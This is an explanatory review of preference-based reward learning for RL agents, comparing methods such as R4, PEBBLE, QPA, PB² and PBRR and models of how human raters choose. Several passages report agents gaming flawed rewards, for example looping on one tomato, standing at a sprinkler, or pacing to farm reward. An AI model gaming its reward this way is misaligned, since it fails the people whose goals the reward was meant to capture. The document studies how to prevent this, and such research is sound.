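Preference-based methods can fail even when every label is correct. Kharyal and colleagues tested four established methods on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, using a scripted rater that made no mistakes. The agents finished with average returns between 5 and 30 out of a possible 1,000. Agents trained with the researchers' own method, R4, averaged 537.

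An agent may get a low return because the learned reward is wrong, or because the reward is right but the agent never finds the behaviour it rewards.

### The older methods

Recent studies mostly use these five methods as baselines.

| Method | Labels | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Comparisons | Explore before the first label, and rescore old experience whenever the reward changes |
| SURF | Comparisons | Add artificial labels for unlabelled pairs, and crop clips to get more data |
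| QPA | Comparisons | Choose pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour |
| Preference PPO | Comparisons | Fit a Bradley-Terry reward and train with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh behaviour |
| RbRL | Ratings | Sort single clips into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" |

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RbRL, in which people rate individual clips instead of comparing pairs. A person who compares two bad clips can say which is less bad, but not that both are bad. Ratings also order more pairs for the same number of judgments. If someone sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, the ratings order 4,000 pairs, while 100 comparisons order at most 100.

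To fit a reward, RbRL rescales the predicted returns of the rated clips to run from 0 to 1. It then places class boundaries B₀, B₁ and so on, so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there. The modelled probability that a clip with rescaled return x belongs to class i is proportional to

exp(−k × (x − Bᵢ) × (x − Bᵢ₊₁))

where a larger k assumes more consistent raters. The exponent is positive only between the two boundaries. Training makes the recorded ratings as probable as possible.

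This loss constrains the reward more than the ratings do. Suppose three classes divide the range evenly, k is 30, and a person rates a clip with a true rescaled return of 0.6 as "neutral". The model gives that rating a probability of 0.79 if the predicted return is 0.6, but 0.93 if it is 0.5. Fitting therefore pulls the prediction away from the true return and towards the middle of the class.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the loss ignores the order of the classes. That seems overstated, because all the probabilities depend on a single return. With the same three classes, a clip rated "good" adds 3.4 to the loss if its predicted return is in the middle of "neutral" and 13.4 if it is in the middle of "bad". The paper's remedy, which also treats the ratings as numbers to predict, did beat RbRL on six DeepMind Control Suite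 tasks with scripted ratings.

### R4's ranking loss

R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL) uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it draws one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. In the paper's example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward function ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

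((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67

and it would be 0 if the ranks matched the ratings. Like Soft-TAC, R4 trains on a smooth approximation, because exact ranks change in jumps.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes R4's loss exactly when it gives every clip a higher return than any clip in a lower-rated class. The proof assumes noise-free ratings, exact ranks and a family of models that contains the rater's reward function. With three classes, a version of the result also holds for smoothed ranks if each is off by less than 0.45. Under the proof's assumptions, the rater's reward function always minimizes R4's loss but may not minimize RbRL's.

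However, a method can keep the true reward among its candidates without identifying it. In the earlier car example, a person might rate a crash "bad", staying parked "neutral" and a safe drive "good". Returns of −50, 0 and 10 fit these ratings, and so do returns of −200, 0 and 10. The two sets rank risky driving and staying parked differently, and more ratings of the same three outcomes would not show which set is correct. The ratings also don't determine how to order clips within a class or how to score behaviour that nobody rated.

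If the ratings are noisy, the loss fits each clip's average rating, so the clips stay in the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Kharyal and colleagues tested this on a task where a cart balances a double pendulum, by moving randomly chosen ratings up or down one class. R4 with 80 per cent of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10 per cent altered. But episodes of this task end when the pendulum falls, which may account for some of R4's robustness.

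### Six tasks with scripted labels

The main experiments collected labels while the agent trained, gave every method the same number of labels, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average benchmark returns at the end of training.

| Task | R4 | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 246 | 367 | 627 | 77 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 154 | 293 | 215 | 239 |
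| Cheetah, running | 748 | 464 | 496 | 502 | 111 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 107 | 142 | 59 | 438 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 215 | 120 | 63 | 467 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all the baselines on three tasks and had a significantly higher final return on four, which were all the tasks except the quadruped ones. On the quadruped tasks, RbRL did about as well as R4.

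The paper's detailed statistics support a weaker claim. Measured by area under the learning curve, R4 learned significantly faster than every baseline only on the humanoid, at the paper's threshold of p < 0.0125. On walking, R4's final return averaged 737 and QPA's 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. With five runs each, this gap could easily be luck, so the reported p-value of 0.005 probably comes from treating episodes from the same run as independent results. The gap on the humanoid is so large that the result doesn't depend on such details.

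The baselines' results also vary between studies. RbRL did worse than PEBBLE on walking in Kharyal and colleagues' tests, but White and colleagues had found that RbRL with five or six classes beat a comparison-based method on the walker. They also found that using more classes helped on the walker but hurt on the quadruped. When Kharyal and colleagues gave the baselines R4's schedule for collecting labels, the baselines did no better and sometimes worse, so the schedule alone does not explain R4's lead.

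With equal numbers of labels, people would have to watch twice as many clips for PEBBLE, SURF or QPA as for R4, because a comparison requires two clips and a rating only one. If viewing time accounts for most of the effort, R4's advantage is larger than the table shows. But a rating can also carry more information than a comparison, so some of R4's lead may come from the kind of label rather than the loss.

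The scripted ratings were also finer than a person's would be. Early in training, the program used up to 17 classes, most of them for poor behaviour. On the humanoid task, one boundary was at a return of 0.01 on a scale up to 1,000. Scripted comparisons make equally fine distinctions, so this isn't necessarily unfair to the baselines. But the crowd in the walker study often judged two flailing robots to be tied, so people might not be able to supply ratings as fine as those R4 received early in training.

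### Eight people rate an arm and a hopper

Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, most of them with a background in computing. Seven rated clips of the Reacher arm, and six rated clips of a hopper. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers fitted five rewards to 100 ratings from each person and trained a new agent on each frozen reward.

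| Task | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant. But this study compared R4 only with RbRL, and nobody labelled pairs, so it provides no evidence that R4 does better than PEBBLE, SURF or QPA when people supply the labels. For the same reason, the participants' low workload scores are not evidence that rating is easier than comparing, although White and colleagues report that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating.

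On Reacher, agents trained on R4's rewards scored much worse on the benchmark than the average clip the raters had watched. Those clips were complete episodes with an average return of −13.3. The raters' preferences may explain part of this shortfall. The raters were instructed to prefer slow, controlled movement, and a slow arm spends longer away from the target. A blind comparison of the trained agents with the original clips would help show whether they do.

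Early endings are a problem in the hopper task. Clips lasted up to 200 steps but stopped when the robot fell, and the instructions put immediate falls at the bottom of the scale and repeated hops at the top. A clip's length would therefore predict many of the ratings. Giving the same positive reward at every step would also fit those ratings, but the study includes no agent trained that way. With the benchmark's usual bonus of 1 per step for healthy posture, a hopper that stood still for a full episode would score about 1,000, which is more than RbRL's agents scored and not far below the scores of R4's agents.

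### A drone that has to fly loops

Acrobatic flight is a harder test because a half-finished manoeuvre looks nothing like a finished one. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward function rewards speed along a target circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. With 1,000 comparisons from a scripted rater, Preference PPO reached 55.2 per cent of the return of an agent trained directly on that function, while the researchers' own method, REC, reached 88.4 per cent.

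REC fits five reward networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty about the reward. Write m for a clip's average predicted return and s for the uncertainty in it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives way to

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the predicted returns differ by 2, the model expects the rater to choose the better clip 92 per cent of the time when each s is 1, and 68 per cent when each is 3. REC also pays the agent a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Before each refit, it restarts the network that predicted the newest labels worst.

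The researchers added these parts one at a time. The figures are the best evaluation returns during training, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Walker, walking | Drone, looping |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 829 ± 55 | 154 ± 174 |
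| With restarts as well (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

The drone results vary too much to support much confidence in the 88.4 per cent figure. REC's lead over Preference PPO is about 1.4 times its standard error. Adding the bonus lowered the average return by almost half, and then adding restarts more than doubled it. This pattern may be a real interaction or just noise.

The first row suggests that the reward was often not the problem, since even agents trained on the hand-written reward varied widely. Merk and colleagues say that agents frequently failed to explore beyond an initial half-flip, and a better-fitted reward is little help to an agent that never produces a full loop to be judged. Preference PPO did not fail altogether, because its best policy performed continuous loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the best policy from every other approach.

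Another agent learned from 1,000 comparisons by a person, and it too flew loops in simulation and on the real drone. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the person's choices matched the hand-written reward on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7 per cent), compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

Merk and colleagues blame this low agreement on the hand-written reward, because the annotator designed it and knew the task well. This is plausible, since the formula penalises jerky commands, which a viewer can hardly see, and has no term for how a manoeuvre looks as a whole. But the figure describes one person, and the program had selected some of the pairs because the reward networks disagreed about them, so many were probably close. The researchers did not measure how often the annotator would make the same choice twice. If that figure were 65 per cent, much of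 the disagreement would come from the annotator's inconsistency rather than a fault in the formula.

The annotator then taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight, a task for which nobody had written a reward. Like the hopper's backflip, this is good evidence that comparisons can convey a new task, but in both cases the person who judged the result had also supplied the labels.

### Labels about behaviour the agent has left behind

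A method can also waste labels. PEBBLE chooses pairs to be labeled from a store of everything the agent has done, often the pairs on which its reward networks disagree most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such pairs can improve the learned reward overall without helping the agent, because they show situations it no longer visits.

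They demonstrated this in a 10 × 10 arena, where an agent moves from a start to a goal, by plotting the selected segments alongside the places the current policy visited. Whether PEBBLE chose segments at random or by disagreement, most lay outside the area the policy visited. Choosing recent segments instead led to much better learning. QPA builds on this result by choosing segment pairs only from the latest behaviour and giving recent experience more weight in the agent's training.

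A second experiment supports the diagnosis more directly. On simulated locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues drew 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs from the whole store and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance fell even though the number of labels was the same, so older pairs were less useful than recent ones, at least to the agent being trained.

But this explains only part of PEBBLE's failures. In Kharyal and colleagues' experiments, QPA outperformed PEBBLE on both walker tasks and the cheetah, but did worse on the two quadruped tasks and the humanoid.

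Hu and colleagues want QPA to learn a reward that is accurate near the current policy rather than everywhere, and they acknowledge that it may differ from the true reward. This makes sense if the aim is to train one agent, but McKinney and colleagues' cheetah experiments suggest that such a reward may be a poor guide for training a new one.

### Settling too early on one kind of behaviour

Asking for more comparisons may not help if they only cover the agent's current behaviour and that behaviour is wrong. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) give an example from a maze. After four comparisons, QPA and their own method, PB², had learned similar rewards that favoured the upper left, although the best path leads elsewhere. After 20 comparisons, the QPA agent was still in the upper left. Its clips all showed small variations on the same mistake, so the labels gave no evidence of a better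 route.

PB² trains three agents on one learned reward. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises it. Each of the others maximises

r(s, a) + λ × ln q(i | s)

where r is the learned reward and q(i | s) is the probability a classifier gives that agent i, and not one of the others, produced state s. The extra term applies only while the agent's learned return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. With λ = 0.5, it is about −0.55 in a state where the classifier cannot tell the three agents apart and 0 in a state that only agent i visits (before some rescaling). The agents therefore spread out without abandoning the task. In the maze, one of them eventually found a better path, the comparisons favoured it, and the updated reward drew the other two there.

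Having several agents is not enough without the extra term. Driss and colleagues also tested a version that removed this term and gave each agent its own reward network. The networks soon became so similar that the agents behaved much like a single QPA agent.

The average scores support the diagnosis only moderately. In an open arena, PB² scored −211 after four comparisons and QPA scored −406, but after ten comparisons QPA was slightly ahead (−112 against −127). In the maze, PB² had the lowest score of five methods after eight comparisons and the highest after 20 (146 against QPA's 111). Each score is an average of five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

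On the larger robot tasks, PB² and QPA were about equal with perfect labels. PB² did better when the scripted rater answered at random whenever two returns were within 10 per cent of each other. On walking, PB² then reached about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This has more to do with the questions than with dead ends, because PB²'s three different agents produce pairs that are easier to tell apart, so fewer labels are random. The same should hold for people, but Driss and colleagues used only scripted raters.

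### Too few labels to correct a flawed reward

Learning a reward function from scratch can require more preference labels than people will supply. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Cao and colleagues' earlier residual method also does this, but PBRR differs in which behaviours it compares and how it uses the resulting preference labels.

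PBRR always compares the current agent with a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The reference policy can be mediocre, since it only has to be better than the agent's worst behaviour. Suppose the hand-written reward gives an exploit a return of 10 and the reference behaviour a return of 4, but the rater prefers the reference. A correction could raise the 4 or lower the 10. PBRR penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so it mostly lowers the 10. It also penalises any change to the reward on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties shrink as more labels come in.

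Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. After two updates, PBRR outperformed every baseline on the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks and matched the best baseline on traffic. A method that learned from scratch still did worse than PBRR on the first three, even with PEBBLE's initial exploration added. The researchers suggest that broad exploration helps little when most of an agent's possible actions are bad, as with insulin doses.

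These label counts are still far more than one person would want to provide. Two updates used 722 comparisons on the grid and 12,482 on the pandemic task. At four seconds each, the pandemic comparisons would take 14 hours, and a person would surely need longer to judge 192 days of lockdown policy than a hopping robot. A program supplied all the labels, using the true reward.

PBRR's rewards also passed a form of the retraining test. Other training runs on the repaired rewards worked reliably, and longer training gave the same or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks. On insulin dosing, longer training eventually made the agent worse, so the agent could still exploit the repaired reward.

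### Wrong rewards and failed searches

Scoring a behaviour known to be good with the learned reward can show why a trained agent failed. If the good behaviour's return is lower than the agent's, the reward is wrong. If it is higher, the reward ranks those two behaviours correctly and the agent failed to find the better one. Tien and colleagues' robots failed in the first way, with the worse agent always getting the higher learned return.

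The tomato grid is simple enough to show how a wrong reward and poor exploration each arise. The true reward counts each tomato once, on the agent's first visit. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch counted every visit. In the labelled runs, visiting more tomato squares had always been better, so the data did not distinguish the two rules. The agent looped on a single tomato, where it could collect the learned reward up to 100 times in a 100-step episode but the true reward only once. More exploration would not have helped unless someone had labelled the looping as bad and the learned reward had changed.

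Cao and colleagues' residual method failed on the same grid for a different reason. The agent also gets the flawed reward for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered, so it went straight there and passed three tomatoes on the way. The comparisons favoured runs that visited more of those three, so the correction raised the reward there and gave the agent even less reason to go elsewhere. It never visited the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, so no clip showed them and no label could correct their value.

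Robot studies rarely report enough to show whether a method failed because of its learned reward or because of how its agent learned from that reward. On the running cheetah, Kharyal and colleagues used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely each learned reward's ranking of behaviour matched the benchmark's. PEBBLE's reward scored 0.88 and R4's 0.60, yet R4's agents had a final return of 748 and PEBBLE's 464. Such returns would usually be taken to mean that PEBBLE failed to learn the reward, but the coefficients suggest it learned the better one. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, because each covers only behaviour from that method's own training. Training new agents on both frozen rewards, with the same algorithm and number of steps, would show which of the two problems PEBBLE had on this task.

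## Errors in the assumed model of how people choose

An agent can maximise its learned reward and still do the wrong thing if that reward was fitted using a wrong model of how the rater chooses. Nearly every method so far assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to summed reward. If people choose by some other rule, the learned reward will include the effects of that rule.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger at the end of a corridor and earns −1 for each step until it arrives. A rater compares a step towards the charger with a step away from it. Both earn the same reward, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the rater can see that stepping away wastes time, and picks the step towards the charger in 88 per cent of comparisons. A program that fits the standard model to these choices therefore estimates that the step towards the charger earns 2 more than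 the step away. The true difference is 0, but more data won't correct the estimate, which could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 after 100 comparisons and will be almost exactly 2 after a million.

### Choosing by reward or by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each segment a different score S:

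- summed reward (also called partial return): S = Σ r_t
- regret: S = −Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

V\*(s) is the return an optimal agent expects from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return it expects if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The bracket is the cost of a mistake, which is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. Its negative is called the advantage of the action. If outcomes don't depend on chance and there is no discounting, the regret of a whole segment simplifies to

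regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

The regret model counts both the rewards in the clip and how much the agent's prospects improve or worsen from the clip's start to its end.

In the corridor, a robot that starts five steps from the charger and takes two steps towards it has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away instead, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that the rater will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

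The models can also predict opposite preferences. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and most people would surely prefer it.

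### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the rater's. The proof assumes unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of a given length, so the best-fitting reward function reproduces the rater's choice probabilities exactly. A segment's regret is never below 0, and it is 0 only when every action in the segment is optimal. Segments with zero regret therefore rank highest under both the fitted function and the rater's. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, so the two functions have the same optimal policies.

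The rater must actually choose by regret, the candidate functions must include the rater's own, and the program must be able to compute V\* and Q\* for each candidate. Unlike the standard model, this doesn't require the rater to make errors. Potential shaping can reverse a comparison of summed rewards, but it leaves every regret unchanged because the change in V\* exactly cancels the change in summed reward.

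Choices based on summed reward do not always reveal which action is better on average. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were only 9. In both cases, a rater who compares summed rewards without error ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last. A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe action in the second, even when the risky one would have won.

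Tasks that end early cause another problem, because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot be used to detect a constant added to the reward at every step. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where the standard model failed badly on grids with an end state until they added a workaround.

### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. They first taught the workers the reward function as amounts of money: a gain of 50 dollars for reaching the destination, a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small gains and losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

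On choices not used in fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. In other words, the typical probability given to the choice a person actually made was 54 per cent under summed reward and 57 per cent under regret. Regret is the better description, but neither is a good one. (Ties account for some of the remaining loss, since each costs at least 0.69 under either model.)

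Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip.

The researchers also fitted a reward function under each model, computed an optimal policy for it and scored that policy on the true reward. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with about 18 to 90 choices, but both models always did with 180 or more. Using the poorer model of human choice therefore did little harm with enough data, at least on this grid, where the reward function had only a few weights to learn.

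Even so, the comparison gave summed reward an advantage. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help that model, and without those pairs it did worse than a policy that acts at random.

### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

The regret model sums advantages the way the standard model sums rewards. So if people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by summed reward, the best-fitting function is the advantage function, possibly shifted by a constant. Knox and several colleagues pointed this out in a 2024 follow-up. In the corridor, the program learns 0 for a step towards the charger and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both.

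This mistake can be harmless. The advantage function is the true reward after potential shaping, averaged over chance outcomes. It therefore ranks every policy in that environment correctly, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. It also makes the agent's task easier, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest advantage.

But the advantage function depends on the environment in which people gave their answers. If someone moves the charger to the other end of the corridor, a reward of −1 per step still trains the robot to reach it, while the learned function sends the robot to the old location.

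The unknown constant can also cause bad behaviour. Suppose three-quarters of the recorded steps lead away from the charger, and the program shifts the learned rewards so that they average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did. A step towards the charger is now worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. A robot that paces back and forth gains 1 every two steps for ever, whereas reaching the charger would end its reward.

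One way to avoid the confusion is to stop calling the fitted function a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point to contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to fit a policy directly. This also avoids recalculating V\* whenever the candidate reward changes, which would take a lot of computation for a simulated walker. But it produces a policy for one environment, with no separate reward function for training a later agent.

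### Changing how raters answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the same kind of delivery game to try to get people to choose as the model assumes, rather than changing the model. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these scores. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

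| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Did choices move towards the model? | Did learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, they got worse |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
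| | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the score can't be done in practice, because nobody has the true reward needed to calculate it, so that result shows only that people's choices can be influenced. Training and rewording are usable, but the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the tests compare individual choices, up to 50 per person, and choices by the same person are not independent. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of an effect.

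In the third row, training made people's choices fit summed reward better, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what can be identified using summed reward. A rater's choices can follow a model closely and still leave out information that the program needs.

People also seem to lean towards choosing by regret without being trained to. In the different game, regret fitted the control group's choices better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to use it.

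The wording of a question can shift people's choices towards a different preference model from the one intended. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would count lucky outcomes as well as good decisions. The group's choices moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model.

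### Better measurement or different answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. Their experiments support this in a limited sense. Participants had learned a known reward function, and most interventions led to learned rewards that served it better.

But the researchers supplied the goal, so the experiments cannot show what happens when people bring their own. A person who wants a robot to walk safely may dislike a lunge that is about to end in a fall. If the instructions say to judge only what the clip shows, as Christiano and colleagues' did, the person's answer will fit the summed-reward model better but leave out this worry. The program can still learn that falls are bad if other clips show them, but otherwise the instruction has removed the only evidence that the person wanted to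 avoid them.

Neither question is neutral. People know both that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a bad idea, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. Researchers could test which wording captures intent better by letting people choose their own goal for a robot, training one agent on their answers to each question, and asking them to pick between the agents without knowing which is which. The published experiments do not include this test.

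### Beliefs about the agent and its world

The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. Raters may not believe this, and they may be right. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a short route that ends near a cliff and a longer route that avoids it.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points, driving off the cliff −50, and taking the detour −2. The short route is better only if the agent goes over the edge less than once in 30 trips. A rater who assumes perfect driving will recommend it even to an agent that falls once in 10 trips. The most useful labels therefore depend on how skilled the agent will be after training, which the rater has to guess.

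Dandekar and colleagues also show that people's preferences depend on what they believe the agent can do. This suggests another explanation for the drifting standards that Ji and Chen found. A rater who sees an agent improve may start to prefer bolder behaviour because the agent can now carry it out, even though what the rater wants has not changed.

People can also be wrong about the environment. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route to a cookie past holes. Everyone had the same goal, but half, chosen at random, read that the ground was firm, and the rest read that it was slippery. Participants then gave feedback in three ways: they chose between two routes, dragged a route into a better shape, and placed obstacles to interrupt a bad plan. They never saw the elf walk, so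 they had no chance to correct their beliefs about the ground.

The researchers measured how closely the feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than firm ground. They also asked participants how likely the elf was to slip, so that they could estimate how much of the effect came from this belief. When the pictures showed grass, reading that the ground was firm changed the belief, which moved the feedback towards the firm-ground routes by 0.59 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.92). With pictures of ice, the shift was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55).

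The message also had an effect of similar size that did not pass through the measured belief. Some participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers found no significant difference between the types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably would not solve the problem.

Shaheen and colleagues did not fit a reward function, but an example shows how a rater's false belief would distort one. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks the ground is slippery and usually prefers a detour of four extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. A program that assumes the ground is firm can fit this preference only by giving the squares near the holes a total penalty of more than 4. An agent trained on that reward would keep taking the detour even where the ground is safe. More answers from people with the same false belief would make the estimate of the penalty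 more precise without correcting the error.

People who rate simulated robots are likely to have subtler false beliefs than in the example of the ice warning. Few raters know how much torque a simulated cheetah's joints can produce, or whether a strange posture is about to end in a fall.

### Mistakes that depend on the clip

Random slips make differences in reward look smaller, even though raters still choose the better clip in most comparisons. If a rater flips one answer in ten, they choose the better clip 80 per cent of the time instead of 88 when the true gap in reward is 2, and the standard formula gives an estimated gap of 1.4. Even when the true gap is enormous, they choose the better clip only 90 per cent of the time, which gives an estimate of 2.2. If the model doesn't allow for slips, more data will not correct this, and the learned reward for a disastrous crash may be only somewhat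 lower than for a parked car.

People probably also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) varied which labels a scripted rater got wrong while keeping the number of wrong labels fixed. It used RIME, a method designed to detect and correct bad labels. The table shows average returns over five runs with 30 per cent of labels wrong.

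| Which labels were wrong | Walker, walking | Cheetah, running | Quadruped, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those for the most similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the learned reward was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the previous two | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All three kinds of concentrated error did more damage than random errors on the cheetah and the quadruped, but none did on the walker. Returns varied between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Still, the same error rate can clearly have very different effects.

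RIME searches for labels that conflict with the reward network's predictions, so it has little basis for detecting wrong labels when the network has no firm prediction about them. Across noise types and rates, at least one method without correction beat RIME in 94 per cent of cases on the cheetah, 63 per cent on the walker and 56 per cent on the quadruped.

These scripted errors are harsher than ordinary confusion. The program always gave the wrong answer on the pairs where the reward was least certain, while a person who cannot tell two clips apart would be right about half the time. A person would consistently choose the worse clip only if something misled them, such as a camera angle that hides the ball in a football task.

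When a vision-language model is the rater, its errors look more like ordinary confusion. Li and colleagues found that a small model mislabelled 46 per cent of image pairs in a task where a cart balances a pole, almost as many as guessing would. Yet the agent trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same rate of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the resulting reward, and nobody has yet measured which comparisons human raters get wrong on these tasks.

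### Raters who mislead or disagree

When several people supply labels, a program can try to learn whom to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value α_k and model that rater's choices as

P_k(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (R(A) − R(B))))

If A's return is 2 higher, a rater with a trust of 1 picks A 88 per cent of the time, one with a trust of 0 picks it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 picks it 12 per cent of the time. The last rater's answers are as informative as the first's if the program reverses them.

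The labels alone cannot show which raters answer backwards. Reversing the sign of the reward function and of every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so two opposite reward functions always fit equally well. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every rater, so that the majority of raters determines the sign of the reward function.

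In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who answered backwards, the method found the right direction every time, but it never did with one reliable rater and three backward ones. With ten raters, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time across all possible mixtures in which reliable raters outnumbered backward ones. It also reportedly produced better policies than PEBBLE and RIME on robot tasks with three reliable raters and one backward one.

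All of these simulated raters shared one reward function, so the experiments do not cover honest disagreement. If most raters wanted the cheetah to run fast and one wanted it to move calmly, that rater would often choose against the majority, and the program could learn to reverse those answers as if they were sabotage.

Ignoring disagreement among raters also distorts the learned reward. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer the fast clip and 40 per cent always prefer the calm one, the standard formula gives the fast clip a reward 0.4 higher. That difference would fit a single person who is nearly indifferent, but every rater has a firm preference. Collecting more answers from the same mixture of raters would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

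### Which errors more data removes

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that cannot see the full state and has to infer it with a learned model of the environment. Their upper bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. The second depends on mistakes in the environment model and can be reduced with more recordings of the environment, but not with more comparisons. The third comes from a stabilising term in the fit. The bound assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it does not cover errors in the preference model itself.

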